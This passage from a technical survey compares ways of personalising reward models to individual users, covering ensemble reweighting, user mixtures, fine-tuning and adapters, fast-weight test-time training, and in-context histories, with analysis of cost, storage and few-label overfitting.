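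Computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that run an optimisation. These times exclude the time the backbone needs to process the user's pairs. The difference matters little for one user, but for a million users the total is 10 minutes, compared with 23 to 32 hours.

VRF's uncertainty is narrower than its motivation suggests. Lee, Kweon and colleagues argue that someone whose choices spread over several styles should have a more uncertain estimate than someone who always picks the same style. But the spread of the combined distribution is

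$$\sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},$$

which depends on the spread $\sigma_i$ of each choice's distribution and not on whether their centres agree. Two choices with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5 whether they point to the same style or to opposite ones. Since the network processes each choice separately, it can't widen the estimate because two of them conflict. The user's spread also has no effect on the weights if all the base functions have the same spread, because it then changes every distance by the same amount.

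VRF also moves the predicted probability towards 50% when the base functions disagree about a pair. For example, if two equally weighted functions give leads of 3 and −1, the average lead is 1, and the prediction drops from 73% to 65%. This correction never changes which answer ranks first, but during training it reduces the influence of pairs on which the user's base functions disagree.

### Earlier users as the candidates

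A developer could also skip the base functions and describe a new user as a mixture of earlier users. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tried this in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, using app screens generated by language models. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of screens, and any two of them agreed on 62% of pairs on average. The system starts by giving these earlier users equal weights, then shows the new user one pair at a time. After each answer, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so earlier users who would probably have given the same answer count for more. It picks each pair to reduce its expected uncertainty about which earlier users the new user resembles. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in its records and takes a weighted vote of the earlier users' labels. A label counts for more if its pair is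 more similar to the new pair and if the person who gave it is more similar to the new user.

The weights here are non-negative, but the sign problem is less severe because each candidate is a whole person with likes and dislikes. Someone who dislikes dark screens can be matched with earlier users who disliked them too. Rare combinations of tastes are harder to handle. In their written explanations, two participants leaned towards imagery and visual polish, but one wanted simple screens and the other wanted complete ones. A new user who shares one person's taste in imagery and another's taste in layout gets a blend of both people's preferences, including those the new user doesn't share. Factorisation can weight the two tastes separately if it has learned a function for each.

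Peng and colleagues tested the method by treating each of the 20 people in turn as new. With no answers from that person, it predicted 61.1% of their choices, compared with 56.5% for an existing model that evaluates interfaces. Eight answers raised this to 62.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other 19 people's judgements, and only about one point came from learning which of them the new user resembled. A factorised model fitted to the same eight answers reached 59.8%, but it lacked the search for similar pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a mixture instead of factorisation.

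Twelve new users then compared screens made for them on the spot. The method's picks won 60% of their comparisons, against 51% for a language model that chose from the same candidates after reading the user's own description of their taste. Peng and colleagues credit the eight choices for the advantage. But this test did not include a system that weighted all the earlier users equally, and the offline results suggest that such a system would have done nearly as well.

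### Compared with HyRe's random heads

HyRe can use any collection of preference pairs, including the many public ones that don't identify the raters. Factorisation needs enough choices from enough people, and an identifier for each person, which can be an anonymous code. Barreto and colleagues don't consider the identifier a strong requirement, since whoever collects the labels already knows which rater gave them. That's true for a company gathering new data, but not for anyone using a dataset that dropped the identifiers or never had human raters.

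A factorised model can learn the disagreements that matter most for personalisation. When users disagree about a feature, such as length, HyRe's training pulls all its heads towards the majority's preference, while factorisation gives the two groups different weights. HyRe has the advantage on features that never vary in the training pairs. If every pair differs only in length, the known users' choices can't show what they think about formality, and nothing trains the base functions to measure it. HyRe's heads would still differ randomly in how they score formality, so a later user could choose among them.

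An experiment by Barreto and colleagues seems to count against building on a pooled model at all. They took a reward model trained without user identities and refitted its last layer to ten choices from each simulated user, which worked no better than leaving it unchanged. They conclude that features learned from pooled labels can't capture differences between people. This is plausible for their simulated users, who each like or dislike 13 measurable features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. When likes and dislikes are equally common, they cancel out in the pooled labels, so representing those features does little to help the model predict the labels.

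But the last layer of their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model has about 2,000 weights, compared with 32 for each user in their own model. Ten choices can't determine 2,000 weights, so the refitting could have failed even if the pooled features were good. HyRe also uses a backbone trained without user identities, yet it gained from a few labels, probably because it restricts the weights so heavily. A fairer test would reduce the pooled features to 32 dimensions before refitting the weights.

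HyRe uses the user's answers only to count each head's errors, while a logistic fit also considers which pairs each base function gets wrong and by how much, so it can find functions that complement one another. If weights can be negative, it can also reverse a function that is consistently wrong about a user and learn from it. HyRe did better with error counts than with the logistic loss, which could eliminate a good head because of one confident mistake. That result doesn't carry over directly, because PReF can shrink its weights to reduce the effect of such a mistake. LoRe has less room to do this because its weights must add up to 1.

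Both approaches fail when a user's taste isn't a weighted sum of the available functions. They also use the same weights for every prompt, so no single weight on shortness suits someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about history. A base function can depend on the prompt, so factorisation could learn one that favours this pattern if enough known users shared it. HyRe could capture the pattern only if some of its heads happened to favour it.

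## Changing the model's parameters for one user

Fine-tuning changes the scoring function itself, so it isn't limited to weighted sums of functions that the developer already has. The developer continues the pooled reward model's training on one user's adaptation set. Each gradient step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

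where $n$ is the number of pairs and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With enough labels, fine-tuning can learn a taste that no earlier user had. But most users give few labels, and the developer may have to repeat the work for every user.

### How much of the model to change

In full fine-tuning, the developer updates every parameter. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradients, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. According to Lee and colleagues, full fine-tuning usually requires hundreds of steps. It produces a separate copy of the whole model for each user, and a server has to load the right copy before it can score that user's answers.

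Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrices alone and adds a small correction to some of them. If $\Theta$ is a matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, user $u$'s version is

$$\Theta_u = \Theta + B_uA_u,$$

where $B_u$ has $d_1$ rows and $k$ columns, and $A_u$ has $k$ rows and $d_2$ columns. The rank $k$ is a small number such as 8. Training changes only $B_u$ and $A_u$, which together are called an adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. LoRA reduces storage far more than computation, since each step still runs forwards and backwards through the backbone.

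Tuning only the last layer, the head, takes the least compute. The backbone runs once per answer, and the developer can then take hundreds of gradient steps on the stored vectors $e(x,y)$ with very little extra compute. This method is therefore fast enough for real-time use. However, the head can only use information already in the vectors. If the head is linear, tuning it is a form of reweighting, with one signed weight for each entry of $e(x,y)$.

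The table compares storage for an 8-billion-parameter model whose backbone produces a 4,096-entry vector. The figures are based on two bytes per number and adapters on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers.

| What the developer stores | Numbers per user | One million users |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 8 billion | 16 petabytes |
| Adapters of rank 8 | 4.2 million | 8.4 terabytes |
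| Last layer | 4,096 | 8.2 gigabytes |

HyRe's error counts for a million users would take about 0.1 gigabytes, at one byte per count. Some developers can't change the parameters at all. Lee and colleagues give the example of medical models that would need recertification after any change.

### Adapters with a shared half

An adapter for one user has to learn which changes to the model are useful and how much of each this user needs. The useful changes may be similar for everyone, so *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives all users the same $B$ and fits only $A_u$ separately for each user. $B$ sets $k$ directions in which the model's output can change, and $A_u$ determines how far the output moves in each direction for a given input.

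For $N$ users and one matrix, the number of parameters to learn falls as follows:

| Method | Parameters for $N$ users | Per user, with $N = 1{,}000$, $d_1 = d_2 = 4{,}096$ and $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $N d_1 d_2$ | 16.8 million |
| Separate adapters | $Nk(d_1 + d_2)$ | 65,536 |
| Shared $B$ | $k(d_1 + N d_2)$ | 32,801 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed from each user falls in a similar way. For a target error of $\epsilon$, and leaving aside logarithms and constants, full fine-tuning needs about $d_1d_2/\epsilon$ labels per user, while the shared method needs

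$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{k d_1}{N} + k d_2\right).$$

With more users, each one needs to give fewer labels to learn the shared $B$, but the $kd_2$ numbers in a user's own $A_u$ must still be learned from that user's labels. In the example, that is 32,768 numbers per user for a single matrix. When users share everything except a linear head, as in reward factorisation, $d_2$ is 1 and the personal part has only $k$ numbers. The analysis gives upper bounds with unknown constants, so it doesn't predict how many labels a user must give, but it suggests that shared adapters suit people who label a great deal.

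Sharing $B$ also adds an error that more labels don't remove. The shared matrix can represent changes in only $k$ directions, so the error remains unless every user's ideal change lies in the same $k$ directions.

Liu and colleagues used a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, training on 5,373 comparisons from each of the five most active annotators. On Llama-3 8B, the shared adapters predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for earlier methods. On the older GPT-J 6B, they predicted 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. The shared-adapter results are the best from three training schedules, and the best schedule differed between the two models. Both of the best schedules began by training one adapter on everyone's data, which suggests that a good common starting point matters here too. The training and test choices came from the same five people, so the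 experiment doesn't show how well the method adapts to a new person, especially with only ten labels.

### Ten labels fit almost anything

Suppose a developer tunes a linear last layer with 2,048 weights on ten of a user's choices. Let $\Delta_i$ be the backbone's vector for the first answer in pair $i$ minus its vector for the second. The layer ranks every pair correctly if its weights $w$ satisfy $w^\top\Delta_i = 1$ whenever the user chose the first answer and $w^\top\Delta_i = -1$ whenever they chose the second. These are ten equations in 2,048 unknowns, so they have infinitely many solutions if no $\Delta_i$ is a linear combination of the others.

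Changing a label only changes the right-hand side of an equation from 1 to −1, so the system remains solvable. A perfect fit therefore exists for all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten pairs, including labels chosen by coin toss. The developer would see 100% training accuracy whether or not the user had any consistent taste. If the pairs are in general position, even 4,096 random labels have a 50% chance of allowing a perfect fit.

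With more dimensions, such a fit predicts new choices less accurately from the same number of choices. Suppose a user's taste is a fixed direction, the user never makes mistakes, and the differences between answers are spread evenly over all directions. A simple estimate of the taste is the sum of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, which points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero weights. After ten choices, this estimate predicts about 78% of new choices correctly in 6 dimensions, 64% in 32 dimensions and 52% in 2,048. Reaching 75% in 2,048 dimensions would take about 3,200 choices.

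Few people provide close to that many. Cai and colleagues dropped users with fewer than six dialogues from the PRISM dataset, and the remaining 1,287 users still averaged about six each. Their other dataset, of Reddit summaries, has about 3,750 pairs per person, but only because they kept the 40 annotators who had labelled at least 50.

LoRA doesn't solve this problem. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix still has 8,192 trainable parameters, and ten labels constrain them very little. Barreto and colleagues tried much smaller networks, replacing their linear reward model with non-linear ones that had three or five hidden layers of 32 units. These models did poorly when adapted to ten choices per simulated user. The researchers think this was probably because the models had too many parameters for so little data.

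Counting parameters can make fine-tuning look worse than it is. A backbone's vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, and if a few directions account for most of the differences between answers, the effective number of dimensions is much smaller than 2,048. Taking only a few small steps from the pooled model also keeps the new model close to it, which limits both overfitting and adaptation. The developer has to choose the number of steps using earlier users' data, as with the scale $\eta$ in HyRe.

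### HyRe against fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues compared HyRe's reweighting with fine-tuning at several sizes of adaptation set on Camelyon17, the tumour-image dataset. HyRe was more accurate with 4 or 8 labelled images, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number rose towards 32. HyRe can only mix its heads, which helps when labels are scarce but limits it when there are enough labels to learn something better.

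The same pattern appeared on synthetic data with five input variables. Training inputs had the label 1 when every variable was between 0 and 1, and the label 0 when every variable was between −1 and 0. At test time, the variables could take any combination of signs, and a random straight boundary determined the labels. The two training regions make up only 2 of the 32 equal-sized parts of the test region, or about 6%. The heads could therefore disagree on the other 94%, which favours reweighting.

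Neither experiment involves preferences. Lee and colleagues' only comparison with fine-tuning on preference data uses Anthropic HH, and there the fine-tuned models had the full training sets, with tens of thousands of pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
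| HyRe, adapted to helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| HyRe, adapted to harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |

This table can't show that HyRe beats fine-tuning when data are scarce, although Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim, along with the synthetic test. The fine-tuned models had plenty of data and did much better than HyRe on the objective they were trained for. For helpfulness, fine-tuning added 5.0 points to the original model's score and HyRe added 0.4. For harmlessness, the gains were 21.1 and 5.5 points. The table lacks a comparison with models fine-tuned on the same few pairs that HyRe received.

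The table shows that fine-tuning can do a lot of damage outside its objective. The model tuned for helpfulness prefers the more harmful answer in 67% of the harmlessness pairs. It seems to have learned that compliance is good, which many of those pairs penalise. If it had merely forgotten what it knew about harm, the rate would be about 50%.

Lee and colleagues say that when HyRe adapts to either helpfulness or harmlessness, it retains or slightly improves performance on the other objective. This is true of adapting to helpfulness, compared with the equally weighted ensemble. But adapting to harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score to 2.1 points below the ensemble's and 3.8 below the original model's. HyRe has smaller side effects than fine-tuning, but also smaller gains.

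These side effects matter for personalisation because a user's choices usually cover only a few topics. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs from a single domain, labelled to favour harmful answers, and the model's preferences reversed in seven other domains. Fine-tuning brought the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, whatever the pairs were about. It also turned the representations of harmful answers towards higher scores, but only when the pairs favoured harm.

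An ordinary user won't supply 1,000 harmful pairs, and a few training steps on ten harmless ones should do far less. But the first effect doesn't require harmful data, so it is still a concern for personalisation. A user's choices about the tone of their emails could weaken a distinction that the model needs for medical questions, and testing the model on more emails wouldn't reveal the problem.

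### Fast weights

Wang and colleagues designed Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT) to get the benefits of changing parameters without running gradient descent for each user. The method rewrites a small part of the network, the fast weights, while the model reads the user's examples. The rest of the parameters stay the same for all users.

In each block of a language model, a small network expands a token's vector into a longer list of activations, $k$, and a matrix $W$ converts this list back to the original length. P-TTT uses $W$ as the fast weights in every sixth block. For each answer, it takes $k$ at the last token, by which point the model has processed the prompt and the whole answer. A mask prevents the model from using either answer while processing the other.

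Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the activations for the chosen and rejected answers in the user's pair $i$. The update is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, 0.5 in the experiments. The vector $v$ is a learned linear transformation of $v_r$, the weights of the reward head, and is meant to point towards higher reward. The update is one step of gradient descent on the loss $-v^\top W(k_i^+ - k_i^-)$, which falls when the chosen answer's output moves along $v$ relative to the rejected one's. Because this loss is linear in $W$, its gradient is just a product of vectors that the forward pass has already computed, so P-TTT needs no backward pass.

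After $m$ pairs, the total change to the matrix is $\eta\, v \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top$. Suppose the model has only one block and the reward head reads its output directly. The score of a new answer with activations $k$ then changes by

$$\Delta r = v_r^\top (W_m - W_0)\,k = \eta\,(v_r^\top v)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\underbrace{k_i^{+\top}k}_{\text{similarity to chosen}} - \underbrace{k_i^{-\top}k}_{\text{similarity to rejected}}\Big).$$

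As long as $v_r^\top v$ is positive, an answer gains if it resembles the answers the user chose more than the ones they rejected.

For example, let $k$ have two entries, one for brevity and one for formality. In the first pair, the user chose an answer with activations $(2, 1)$ over one with $(0, 1)$, and in the second, they chose $(1, 0)$ over $(1, 1)$. The differences are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, which add up to $(2, -1)$. If $\eta\, v_r^\top v = 0.1$, a new answer that is short and informal, $(2, 0)$, gains 0.4, and one that is long and formal, $(0, 1)$, loses 0.1.

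Under the single-block assumption, P-TTT is a kind of reward factorisation in which each activation acts as a base reward function and the sum of the differences gives the user weights. It is also close to the single gradient step that Cai and colleagues' method takes from meta-learned weights for each user, except that P-TTT gives equal emphasis to choices the model already predicts and choices it gets wrong.

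This also means that a developer doesn't have to store a rewritten matrix for each user. Every update to a layer uses the same $v$, so storing the sum of the differences is enough. In the 500-million-parameter Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested, this sum has 4,864 numbers per adapted layer, compared with 4.4 million in the full matrix.

However, the update does not level off as pairs are added. Because a linear loss has no minimum, giving the model the same pair ten times changes the score ten times as much as giving it once. All the experiments used four pairs per prediction, and the shared parameters were trained to work with a correction of that size. With 40 pairs pointing the same way, the correction could outweigh the pooled model's score unless the developer reduced $\eta$ or averaged the differences.

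Four pairs are too few to determine 4,864 weights, whether those are fast weights or a last layer of the same size. P-TTT works despite this because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning of a pooled model, it starts from a model trained for these updates. For each training example, the model updates its fast weights on four of a user's pairs and then predicts another of that user's choices. Gradient descent adjusts the shared parameters to improve that prediction. This training can arrange the activations so that the differences between chosen and rejected answers point in useful directions.

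### What happens if the labels are reversed

In their first theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that if adapting to one user changes one new answer's lead over another by $\Delta M$, adapting to a user who made the opposite choice in every pair changes it by $-\Delta M$. Swapping the labels replaces every $k_i^+ - k_i^-$ with its negative, so the total change to $W$ also changes sign. Because the score is linear in $W$, the change in the lead does too.

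The proof assumes a single block, but in the experiments P-TTT changes several layers. A change in an early layer passes through the non-linear blocks above it, so reversing the labels may not exactly reverse the effect of adaptation. Even with a single block, reversing the labels may not reverse the prediction. If the pooled model gives the first answer a lead of 1 and adaptation on the original labels adds 0.5, adaptation on the reversed labels subtracts 0.5. The lead is then 1.5 or 0.5, so the first answer scores higher in both cases.

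The theorem also holds when adaptation has no effect, or when $v$ points the wrong way and each choice makes the model less likely to agree with the user. Another theorem addresses the direction of the change, but under strong assumptions: $v$ equals $v_r$, the new answer resembles one of the user's examples, and the contributions of all the other examples cancel out exactly. This leaves a single term in the formula for $\Delta r$, and the sign of that term is obvious. Whether trained models respond to labels in practice has to be tested. In a label-reversal test, P-TTT changed its predictions far more often than a model with the same examples in its context.

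### Ablations and speed

Wang and colleagues removed two parts of the design in turn, using the Qwen model. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 have two and four simulated users, each of whom judges answers by a single quality such as honesty. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a different mixture of ten reward models. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent:

| Version | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
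| No personalisation | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Updates at every token | 59.5 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| Language-modelling loss for the updates | 50.1 | 58.2 | 49.9 |

With a loss designed for language modelling instead of the preference loss, the fast weights barely improved on the unpersonalised model. The update evidently has to use information about which answer the user chose, not just change the parameters.

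Updating and applying the fast weights at every token was also much worse than doing so only at the end of each answer. On UF-P-4 it lowered accuracy to chance, eight points below no personalisation. This is probably because the user judged the whole answer, and most of its tokens have little to do with why they liked it. Updating at every token also means that a long answer produces more updates than a short one, so its length alone gives it more influence.

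Once the model has updated its fast weights, it no longer needs the user's examples in its input. Keeping them there gave 75.8%, 64.1% and 61.1%, practically the same as without them. Dropping them saves time because the model doesn't have to attend to a long history whenever it scores an answer. P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to process a batch of 32 samples, 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as keeping the examples in context and 6.21 to 9.72 times as fast as fine-tuning.

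The comparison with fine-tuning depends on an unusual procedure. For every prediction, the researchers reset the model and fine-tuned it again for three steps on four pairs, even when the user was the same as before. A rough count reproduces the result. P-TTT processes ten answers, eight to read the four pairs and two to score a new pair. Three steps of fine-tuning take about as much compute as processing 72 answers, since each step includes a backward pass. Scoring the new pair brings the total to 74, or 7.4 times as much as P-TTT.

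In a real product, the developer would adapt the model once and use it many times. If a user's next 100 comparisons all rely on the same adaptation, the total work is equivalent to processing 208 answers with P-TTT and 272 with fine-tuning, so P-TTT is only about 1.3 times as fast. Its advantage would be larger for users whose adaptation sets change often, or if fine-tuning needed hundreds of steps instead of three. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the fine-tuned models they timed, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning on the same four pairs would have predicted the users' choices better or worse than P-TTT.

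## Putting the user's history in the model's context

Long-context conditioning lets one network serve all users, since only the history in the input differs between them. A new choice takes effect as soon as the developer adds it to the input. The input also keeps the prompts and the order of the choices, both of which error counts and user weights discard. But the network has to infer from raw text how past choices relate to the next one.

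### What attention has to do

*EpiPersona* (2026) gives a typical prompt layout for a judging language model, a general-purpose model that compares answers in place of a person. Each past choice has a block containing the conversation, the two answers, and the user's choice, "First" or "Second". The current conversation and two candidate answers follow, with an instruction to infer which answer the user is more likely to choose.

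A reward model gets the same history $H$ but scores one answer at a time, with the score written as $r(x,y \mid H)$. The developer trains it on known users' choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, including each user's history in the input. A judging model can work without this extra training.

A language model moves information from one part of its input to another through attention. At the last token of the new answer, an attention layer computes

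$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j > 0, \quad \sum_j a_j = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from an earlier token $j$, and $a_j$ is the weight that token gets. A past answer that resembles the new one can get a large weight, but never a negative one. If the user rejected that past answer, it can lower the new answer's score only if $v_j$ already combines the answer's content with the fact that the user rejected it.

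Suppose a user's history has one pair, a short answer and a long answer to the same prompt. Only the label differs between the input for a user who picked the short answer and the input for a user who picked the long one. If the layer retrieves only the content of the two answers, both users get the same scores. To separate them, the network must attach the label to the right answer, in effect multiplying the chosen answer's content by +1 and the rejected answer's by −1, and then compare the result with the new answer. The fast-weight update has this subtraction built in, whereas attention has to learn it from the training data.

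The position of the label also matters. In most language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens. *EpiPersona*'s layout puts the choice after both answers, so the vectors for the answers' tokens can't encode the choice, and the token "First" has to collect the relevant features of the first answer. If a heading such as "Chosen response" comes before the answer instead, the vectors for the answer's tokens can encode the label.

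### Cost and caching

If a user has 40 past pairs, each made up of a 50-token prompt and two 300-token answers, the history comes to $40 \times 650 = 26{,}000$ tokens, while a new prompt and answer come to 350. For an 8-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1, scoring one answer is roughly estimated to take about 107 times as many arithmetic operations with the history as without it. Lee and colleagues give this kind of extra computation as a reason to avoid long-context conditioning in real-time personalisation.

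Most of that work only has to be done once, though, because tokens attend only to earlier ones, so the vectors for the history don't depend on the new prompt. A server can cache those vectors and process only the 350 new tokens for each answer. The new tokens still have to attend to the 26,000 old ones, so scoring an answer takes about 1.9 times as much work as it would without the history. Building the cache takes as much work as scoring about 105 answers without a history, or 1.5 seconds on hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. If a system scores many answers for the same user, this initial work adds little to each one.

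Caching therefore removes most of the objection about speed but creates a storage problem. At two bytes per number, the cached vectors take up 131 kilobytes per token, or 3.4 gigabytes for this one user. Caches for a million such users would take up 3.4 petabytes, about 400 times as much as a million rank-8 adapters. The text takes up only about 100 kilobytes per user, so a developer would probably store the text and rebuild the cache when the user starts a session.

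A cache also works only while the start of the input stays the same. Adding a pair at the end of the history means processing 650 more tokens, but deleting an old pair invalidates the vectors for everything after it. *EpiPersona* retrieves past choices for each new conversation, so the selection changes and the server has to process the retrieved pairs each time. Retrieval therefore saves work only if it selects few pairs.

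Forty pairs is also more than most people have supplied in research datasets. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real people's choices in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The median user has 22 pairs in the PRISM part and seven in the Chatbot Arena part. At 650 tokens each, seven pairs come to 4,550 tokens, a modest input for a current model.

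### Swapping the labels

Wang and colleagues tested whether models use the labels in a history or only the text around them. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, as reward models with four past pairs in the input. They then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of those pairs without changing the answers. They kept a swap only if at least one simulated user fitted the swapped labels and every such user would prefer the other answer in the pair being predicted. A model that followed the labels perfectly would therefore have changed its prediction every time.

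On average, the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right. With fast weights, the figure was 78%.

The models did use the history. On UF-P-2, the dataset with two simulated users, including the history raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. But its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

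The design of the dataset makes such shortcuts easy. Each training example came with four pairs drawn from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million combinations, so nearly all of the 7,516 training examples would have had a unique combination. A network could memorise which preferred answer went with each combination, but this would not help it with new examples.

The share of changed predictions adds less to the accuracy figures than it seems to. A model without any history scores 50% on UF-P-2, as expected if the two users disagree about every test pair. Suppose a model follows the labels on a share $q$ of the pairs and guesses independently of them on the rest. Its accuracy is then $(1+q)/2$, and reversing the labels changes a share $2q/(1+q)$ of its correct predictions. An accuracy of 53.3% implies that $q$ is about 0.07, so the model should change about 12% of its correct predictions.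 The measured share for this model and dataset was 6.8%. Any model with accuracy this low would have shown a low share, so the test mostly confirms that these models had learned very little from the histories that they could apply to new pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tried explaining the labels to the model and instructing it to reward similarity to the chosen answers, during both training and testing. On UF-P-2, this raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% and accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%. On UF-P-4, it lowered the share from 20.8% to 8.2% and accuracy from 60.5% to 58.8%. They conclude that the problem may be intrinsic to this use of context. But their models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, are tiny by current standards, and a small model's failure to follow an instruction is weak evidence of what a large one can do.

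### HyRe against few-shot prompting

Lee and colleagues compared HyRe with few-shot prompting, which puts the labelled pairs in the prompt of a general-purpose language model. They used two subsets of RewardBench, so a dataset again stood in for the user. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, with no labelled pairs and with ten.

| Method | DoNotAnswer, 0 → 10 pairs | Gain | Refusals, 0 → 10 pairs | Gain |
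|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 44.4 → 64.7 | 20.3 | 79.4 → 82.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 46.6 → 63.4 | 16.8 | 61.6 → 72.2 | 10.6 |
| HyRe | 58.6 → 71.3 | 12.7 | 88.9 → 95.2 | 6.3 |

HyRe has the highest accuracy in every column, but it also starts highest, because its backbone had already been trained to score answers and the other two models hadn't. Lee and colleagues infer that reweighting makes better use of the examples than prompting. The gains on DoNotAnswer don't support this, because both prompted models improved more than HyRe. On refusals, HyRe gained more than GPT-4o-mini but less than Llama.

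A model that starts with lower accuracy has more room to improve, so we should also compare the share of errors that ten pairs removed. On DoNotAnswer, they removed 37% of errors for GPT-4o-mini and 31% for both HyRe and prompted Llama. On refusals, they removed 57% for HyRe, 28% for Llama and 14% for GPT-4o-mini. HyRe therefore has a clear advantage only on refusals. A fairer test would compare HyRe with a reward model that has the same backbone, is trained to accept histories in its input, and is given the same ten pairs.

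Both prompted models scored below 50% on DoNotAnswer before they had any examples. Refusing is the right response throughout this subset, so the models may mainly have learned from the first few examples to prefer refusals. A developer could have given them this useful information in a single sentence.

Lee and colleagues also warn that too many examples can harm prompting. GPT-4o-mini's results support this only weakly. On DoNotAnswer, its accuracy rose to 68.7% at 20 examples, then fell slightly to 67.0% at 80. (The paper's text places the drop after ten examples, but its table shows it after 20.) On refusals, accuracy dipped to 78.0% at 40 examples and returned to 82.1% at 80. Llama's accuracy fell sharply on both subsets at 20 examples, to 41.2% and 44.4%, but recovered to 62.6% and 79.0% at 40. If long inputs were the cause, accuracy should have been lower at 40 examples than at 20,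 so a fault in how the researchers formatted or cut off the 20-example prompts seems at least as likely.

### Larger models and longer histories

The evidence on whether larger models use labelled pairs better is mixed. Ryan and colleagues added selected past pairs to the prompts of three Llama models acting as judges. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points on Chatbot Arena and rose by 0.1 on PRISM, while the 70-billion-parameter model's rose by 5.3 and 3.4 points. But in *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the larger model had no such advantage when they added a user's preference history to the prompt. Their 8-billion-parameter judge gained 2.2 and 4.2 points, and their 70-billion-parameter judge gained 1.6 and 3.1.

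The difference may come from how Ryan and colleagues chose the pairs. They tried several sets of pairs for each user and kept the one that best predicted some of the user's other choices. They also included the model's reasoning about each pair. A large model may benefit more from a few well-explained examples than from an unedited list.

More recent tests of stronger models use other kinds of history. *APeB* (2026) covers shopping, where the model has to pick the product a person went on to buy. Histories helped, and shuffling them lowered accuracy for R1 and Qwen3, so the benefit depended on coherent evidence about a particular user. But increasing the history from 60 to 240 records brought no improvement. With raw histories, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased product first in 25.4% of 500 hard sessions, only about two percentage points more than the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

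A history in context should have a clear advantage over HyRe's error counts, which treat old and new choices alike. The text keeps the order of events, so a model could give more weight to recent ones if the user's taste changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with simulated users whose preferences change over months of conversation. A life event causes each change, and the history never states the new preference outright. For example, a new parent might start to want much shorter answers without saying so. All 25 frontier models tested chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Adding retrieval or memory systems didn't recover the lost accuracy, since these can only find statements the user made.

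Context should also let a model apply a preference only where it is appropriate, whereas HyRe and reward factorisation use the same user weights for every prompt. Someone who likes jokes in casual chat presumably doesn't want them in a letter to a court. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether language models with stored user preferences apply only the appropriate ones in formal communication. The models that most reliably applied appropriate preferences were also the most likely to apply inappropriate ones. The models differed more in how strongly they applied preferences overall than in how well they selected among them. Reasoning and explicit instructions to be selective changed this behaviour but didn't fix it.

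These benchmarks concern purchases, changes of preference and generated text. None tests whether a frontier model can predict a person's next choice between two chatbot answers from that person's past choices. The models can hold a user's whole history in context but still infer poorly what the user wants now, which suggests that access to a long history is no longer the main difficulty.

### Written summaries and personas

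A developer can also compress the history into a short description of the user. A 200-token summary is 130 times shorter than the 40 pairs in the earlier example, and its cached vectors take up 26 megabytes instead of 3.4 gigabytes. The user can read and correct the summary, and it works with any language model.

In principle, summarising a user's history can only lose information, so a model that made perfect use of the full history would never do better with the summary alone. When a summary does help, it must be making up for some weakness in the model that reads the history. The results in *APeB* fit this account. GPT-5.2 extracted each shopper's preferences from the history, and the models received these notes instead of the raw records. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 24.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 22.9% to 24.8% for Qwen3-235B, but barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 25.4% to 25.3%. With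 only 500 sessions, gains of one or two points could be chance.

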